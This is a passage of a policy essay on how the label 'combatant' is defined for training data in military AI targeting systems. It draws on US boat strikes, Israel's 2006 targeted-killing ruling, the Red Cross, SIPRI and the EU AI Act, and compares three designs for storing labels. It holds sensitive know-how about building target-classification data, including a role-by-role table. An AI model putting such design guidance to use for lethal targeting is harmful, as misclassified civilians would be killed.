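*The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels*, a case report that the American Society of International Law published in January 2026, describes how officials applied the category. It cites a briefing in which Pentagon officials told members of Congress that they needed to show only a connection to a designated group, even one "as much as three hops away from a known member". A hop is one link in a chain of contacts. If everyone had 50 contacts and no two people shared any, more than 120,000 people would be within three hops of a single member. Real contacts overlap, so the true number would be smaller but would still include many people who had never heard of the group.

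A rule like this would also produce misleadingly good test results. Suppose engineers labelled everyone within three hops a combatant and trained a model on phone records, which show who is in contact with whom. The model could work out the label from those records and would score almost perfectly, but the score would show only that it could reproduce the three-hop rule. There is no sign that anyone has trained a model this way.

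The administration argues that the cartels are armed and organised, that their drugs have killed tens of thousands of Americans, and that the cumulative effect amounts to an armed attack. According to the case report, lawyers unconnected with the administration overwhelmingly reject this. Most of them would say that even in a war, the rules allow attacks only on people who fight or have a continuous combat function, and a man steering a cocaine boat meets neither condition. The administration was also inconsistent. It told Congress that it was in an armed conflict, which would allow it to kill combatants, but also that the strikes were not "hostilities", which would have required Congress's approval after 60 days.

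Few people in the government were in a position to object. An executive order of February 2025 made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all employees, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Officials who questioned the strikes were reportedly "steamrolled or sidestepped". In October 2025 the Senate voted 48–51 against a resolution to end the campaign.

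The classification still stands. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents relatives of two of the dead, counted at least 68 strikes and 227 deaths in the first year and calls all of the dead civilians (ACLU, 2026). The toll had reached 234 by the end of September, and *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports another strike on 30 November. The Justice Department's legal opinion remained secret for more than a year. On 30 September 2026, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" and ordered the government to give it to the court by 14 October so that he could decide whether the public may read it (ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). In November, 16 Ecuadorian fishers who had survived a strike also sued, arguing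 that no armed conflict exists (Wilkins, *Ecuadorian Fishers Who Survived ‘Manifestly Unlawful’ US Boat Strikes Sue Trump Admin*, 2026).

A government can have the authority to define "combatant" and use that authority badly. Secrecy made this case worse because nobody outside the government could read the rule and check it against the people it covered.

### Courts

In 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on the army's policy of killing named members of Palestinian armed groups. The petitioners said the policy had killed close to 300 members of these groups and about 150 bystanders by the end of 2005. The government asked the court to recognise a third category besides combatants and civilians, "unlawful combatants", who could be attacked like soldiers but would have none of a soldier's rights as a prisoner. The petitioners objected that this let the state choose the parts of each existing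 category that favoured it.

In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), Israel's Supreme Court refused the government's request to recognize a separate category of "unlawful combatants". The majority opinion, by the court's former president Aharon Barak, held that members of armed groups are civilians, who lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. But Barak interpreted "for such time" in the army's favor. Someone for whom the group has become a "home", and who carries out one attack after another, remains a target while resting between attacks. In practice, the government got much of what it had asked for, at least for regular fighters.

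Barak decided whether a person's part is direct by asking whether he performs a combatant's function. The court's examples come close to a set of instructions for annotators:

| Role | Direct part in hostilities? |
|---|---|
| Gathering intelligence on the army | Yes |
| Driving fighters to or from the fighting | Yes |
| Driving ammunition to where fighters will use it | Yes |
| Operating or servicing the fighters' weapons, at any distance | Yes |
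| Planning an attack or sending others to carry it out | Yes |
| Selling fighters food or medicine | No |
| Giving money or general logistical support | No |
| Distributing propaganda | No |

Barak's test matches neither the Red Cross's nor the Pentagon's. A mechanic who repairs rifles in a distant workshop is a target for Barak and a civilian for Melzer. The Pentagon would probably count a member of an armed group who handles its general supplies as a target, but Barak would not. Police officers are not on the list. An officer who only arrests thieves does not perform a combatant's function, so Barak's reasoning probably protects him.

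Barak left the cases in between to be decided individually, under certain conditions. The army needs thoroughly verified information and bears a heavy burden of proof. It must arrest the person instead if that is feasible. After each attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person. The summary of the ruling in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch) adds that the court may scrutinise the findings.

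The last condition would be valuable to anyone building a training set, because an independent finding about a man's status after his death is much better evidence than the belief that led to the strike. The judgment also suggests that annotators need a third label besides "combatant" and "civilian", for people whose status depends on facts that nobody has established.

Courts can correct a government's definition, but they hear few cases and are too slow to supply a definition to an engineer who needs one next month. The petition dates from 2002, and the army had killed hundreds of people before the ruling. No court could hear the cases of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked. Some courts will not hear such cases at all, as Zaidan found when he sued over SKYNET.

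### The Red Cross and other outsiders

The Red Cross has studied direct participation in hostilities more closely than most governments, and it does no targeting itself. It has already published guidance on the subject, written by Nils Melzer, and an engineer could turn much of it into labelling instructions. But no government has to follow the guidance, and the American and Israeli positions both differ from it. The Red Cross, which visits prisoners on every side, may also not want to write instructions for a targeting system, because each strike would then seem to have its approval.

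Outsiders are more useful as critics. They could publish a set of difficult cases, including a cook, a driver and a police officer, and ask each government how it would classify them. A refusal to answer would also be informative.

Ministers are probably the best people to settle the definition, because they can bind the army, and voters and judges can hold them to account. But they should do so publicly, with lawyers drafting the rule, engineers supplying the hard cases and courts able to strike it down. If the rule is secret, as in the boat strikes, a minister's decision has little advantage over an engineer's.

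### Does the law apply before the attack?

Some lawyers would say that the definition doesn't need to be settled before training. The duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, and an engineer who labels a file two years earlier does neither. Armies have always kept files full of errors, and the law deals with this by requiring a person to check before anyone fires. A broad label may be harmless if the army uses the model only to decide whom to watch. SIPRI also reports that some experts think the law gives armies wide discretion over what a target profile contains.

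An army must take constant care to spare civilians in all its military operations. In their SIPRI report, Bruun and Bo write that this duty "arguably" starts at the design stage, and they think it includes checking that the training data and the proxies suit the place where the army will use them. Relying only on data from Western media could be negligent, and negligence can be enough for a violation. In an essay for the Red Cross's law blog, Bruun and Bo argue that measures against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice, but in the report they leave that question open and ask governments to answer it.

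The practical argument for settling the definition early is stronger than the legal one. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that armies already use decision-support systems to select and nominate targets, sometimes with little human involvement, and that speed and trust in the output weaken the human check. Dorsey therefore disputes the common assumption that errors in these systems are not critical because a person will catch them. In an extreme case, reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked.

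The speed of checking is partly a choice, however. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 analysts working ten-hour days for 40 days. That is a lot of work, but a large army could do it in a long war. If the Israeli army had done it, the labels in the training set would have mattered much less. Defenders of the first view are right that careful checking can make up for a broad label.

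But the checkers also need a definition. Without a ruling on whether police officers count as combatants, an analyst must decide case by case, and an analyst who learned from the same files as the model will tend to agree with it. Since someone has to settle the definition before the first check anyway, settling it before training takes little more work. It also keeps people out of the training set whom the checkers would later have to remove from the target list.

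Ray Acheson, a critic of SIPRI who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, raised other objections at SIPRI's own event at the United Nations in October 2025. Acheson's *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025) warns that bias may be deliberate and that armies could write the patterns behind signature strikes into code. It argues that governments should keep AI out of military systems instead of repairing it. An expert meeting in Geneva in March 2026 was less categorical, but DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) records that nobody had yet presented evidence that adequate safeguards are possible. Participants also wanted developers to deal with bias early, so that the task does not fall entirely on the soldiers who use the system.

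Acheson's point about intention matters most for disputed labels. SIPRI defines bias as *unintentional* and unfair, so a minister's deliberate decision to count police officers as enemy fighters would not be bias by this definition. SIPRI's main remedy, representative data, would not help either, because even a perfectly representative sample of a group's payroll is drawn from everyone the group pays, whether or not they fight. Stopping the software would also leave the definition unsettled. Officials carried out signature strikes, and reportedly counted unidentified men as enemies, without a trained model.

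### What current rules say about training data

Few existing rules cover labels, and none of the main ones defines "combatant" for training data. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage of an AI system's life. Supporters of legal duties during training can cite that wording, but opponents can reply that the law of war governs attacks, not data preparation. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons, which have run since 2013, leave out systems that only advise a person.

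NATO's AI strategy and a declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 both affirm that the law of war applies. The American declaration also asks governments to let their own defence staff audit data sources, but it is not binding. Britain's main directive on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. A longer handbook followed, but the ministry had still not published the handbook's section on legal governance when Sari and Evans wrote in June 2026. Some government officials told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data, though SIPRI could not tell how many governments agree.

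The most relevant requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules for high-risk systems include a duty to state assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer who had to do that for a column headed "operative" would have to say whether it meant fighters, employees or a mix of the two. The exemption would not cover a police force that bought the same software to look for gang members.

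### Three ways to store the answer

A government that has chosen a definition must still decide how to build it into the system. It could give each person one fixed label, or store several and let users choose among them. Or it could tie each label to a dated ruling and require engineers to relabel the data and retrain the model whenever the ruling changes. No army appears to have published a comparison of these designs, so the table follows an invented police officer through each one. The group that runs the town pays him, he arrests thieves, and he has never fought. The government has ruled that such officers are civilians.

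| Design | His label | What the user sees | If the government later rules that police are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed definition | Civilian | A score of 0.08 | The score stays the same until someone builds a new training set |
| Several labels | Civilian on the Red Cross test, member on a broad reading of the American test, on the payroll | Scores of 0.08, 0.55 and 0.90 | Users look at a different score, and nobody changes a label |
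| Dated ruling with relabelling | Civilian, under the ruling in force | A score of 0.08 and the date of the ruling | Clerks change his label, engineers retrain the model, and the army withdraws its old scores |

A fixed definition is the easiest to understand. Every precision figure relies on the same meaning of "combatant", and no officer can select a wider one. It works badly if allies share the system, because a British analyst and an American one may interpret the same score of 0.08 under different rules. If the database keeps only the label "civilian", nobody can later find the police officers who were given that label and reconsider their status.

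Storing several labels preserves the disagreement. If the three scores differ widely, the analyst learns that the man's status depends on the definition and should look at his job before doing anything else. But an officer whose superiors are demanding more targets can switch to the payroll score, under which the policeman looks like a near-certain match. B. described this change at Lavender, and storing several scores makes it easier. A user who sees 0.90 may also find it hard to forget, even if the rules require using 0.08.

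When labels are changed to follow a ruling, a known person is responsible for each change. Unit 8200's frequent updates in 2021 suggest that retraining is feasible, but correcting the labels is harder. Suppose a database lists 4,000 people as "operatives". Of these, 3,000 have a job on file, and 450 of those are police officers. Clerks could relabel the 450 in a day or two. The other 1,000 files contain only the word "operative", so analysts would have to investigate each person again or leave them all out.

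A ruling can also widen the category. If American engineers had used this design in 2025, the president's decision about the cartels would have led them to label every suspected smuggler in the data a combatant, even with each step working as intended. The design's results depend on the ruling, which is another reason to publish rulings and let courts review them.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture, in which the database keeps the facts about each person, such as his job and who pays him, and a label under each serious definition. Analysts would see only the score for the definition that the government has published, and auditors would see the scores for all of them. A change of ruling would trigger relabelling, and a log would record who ordered it. This would take more storage and clerical work than a single column, and it would still depend on someone having written down each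 person's job.

Retraining alone would not protect the police officer. If the government counted police as members until last week and he scored 0.85 under the old rule, his name may already be on a target list, and an analyst may have copied the score into another agency's file as a sign that he fights. The army would have to trace and remove each copy, which it can do only if each one is marked with the ruling it came from.
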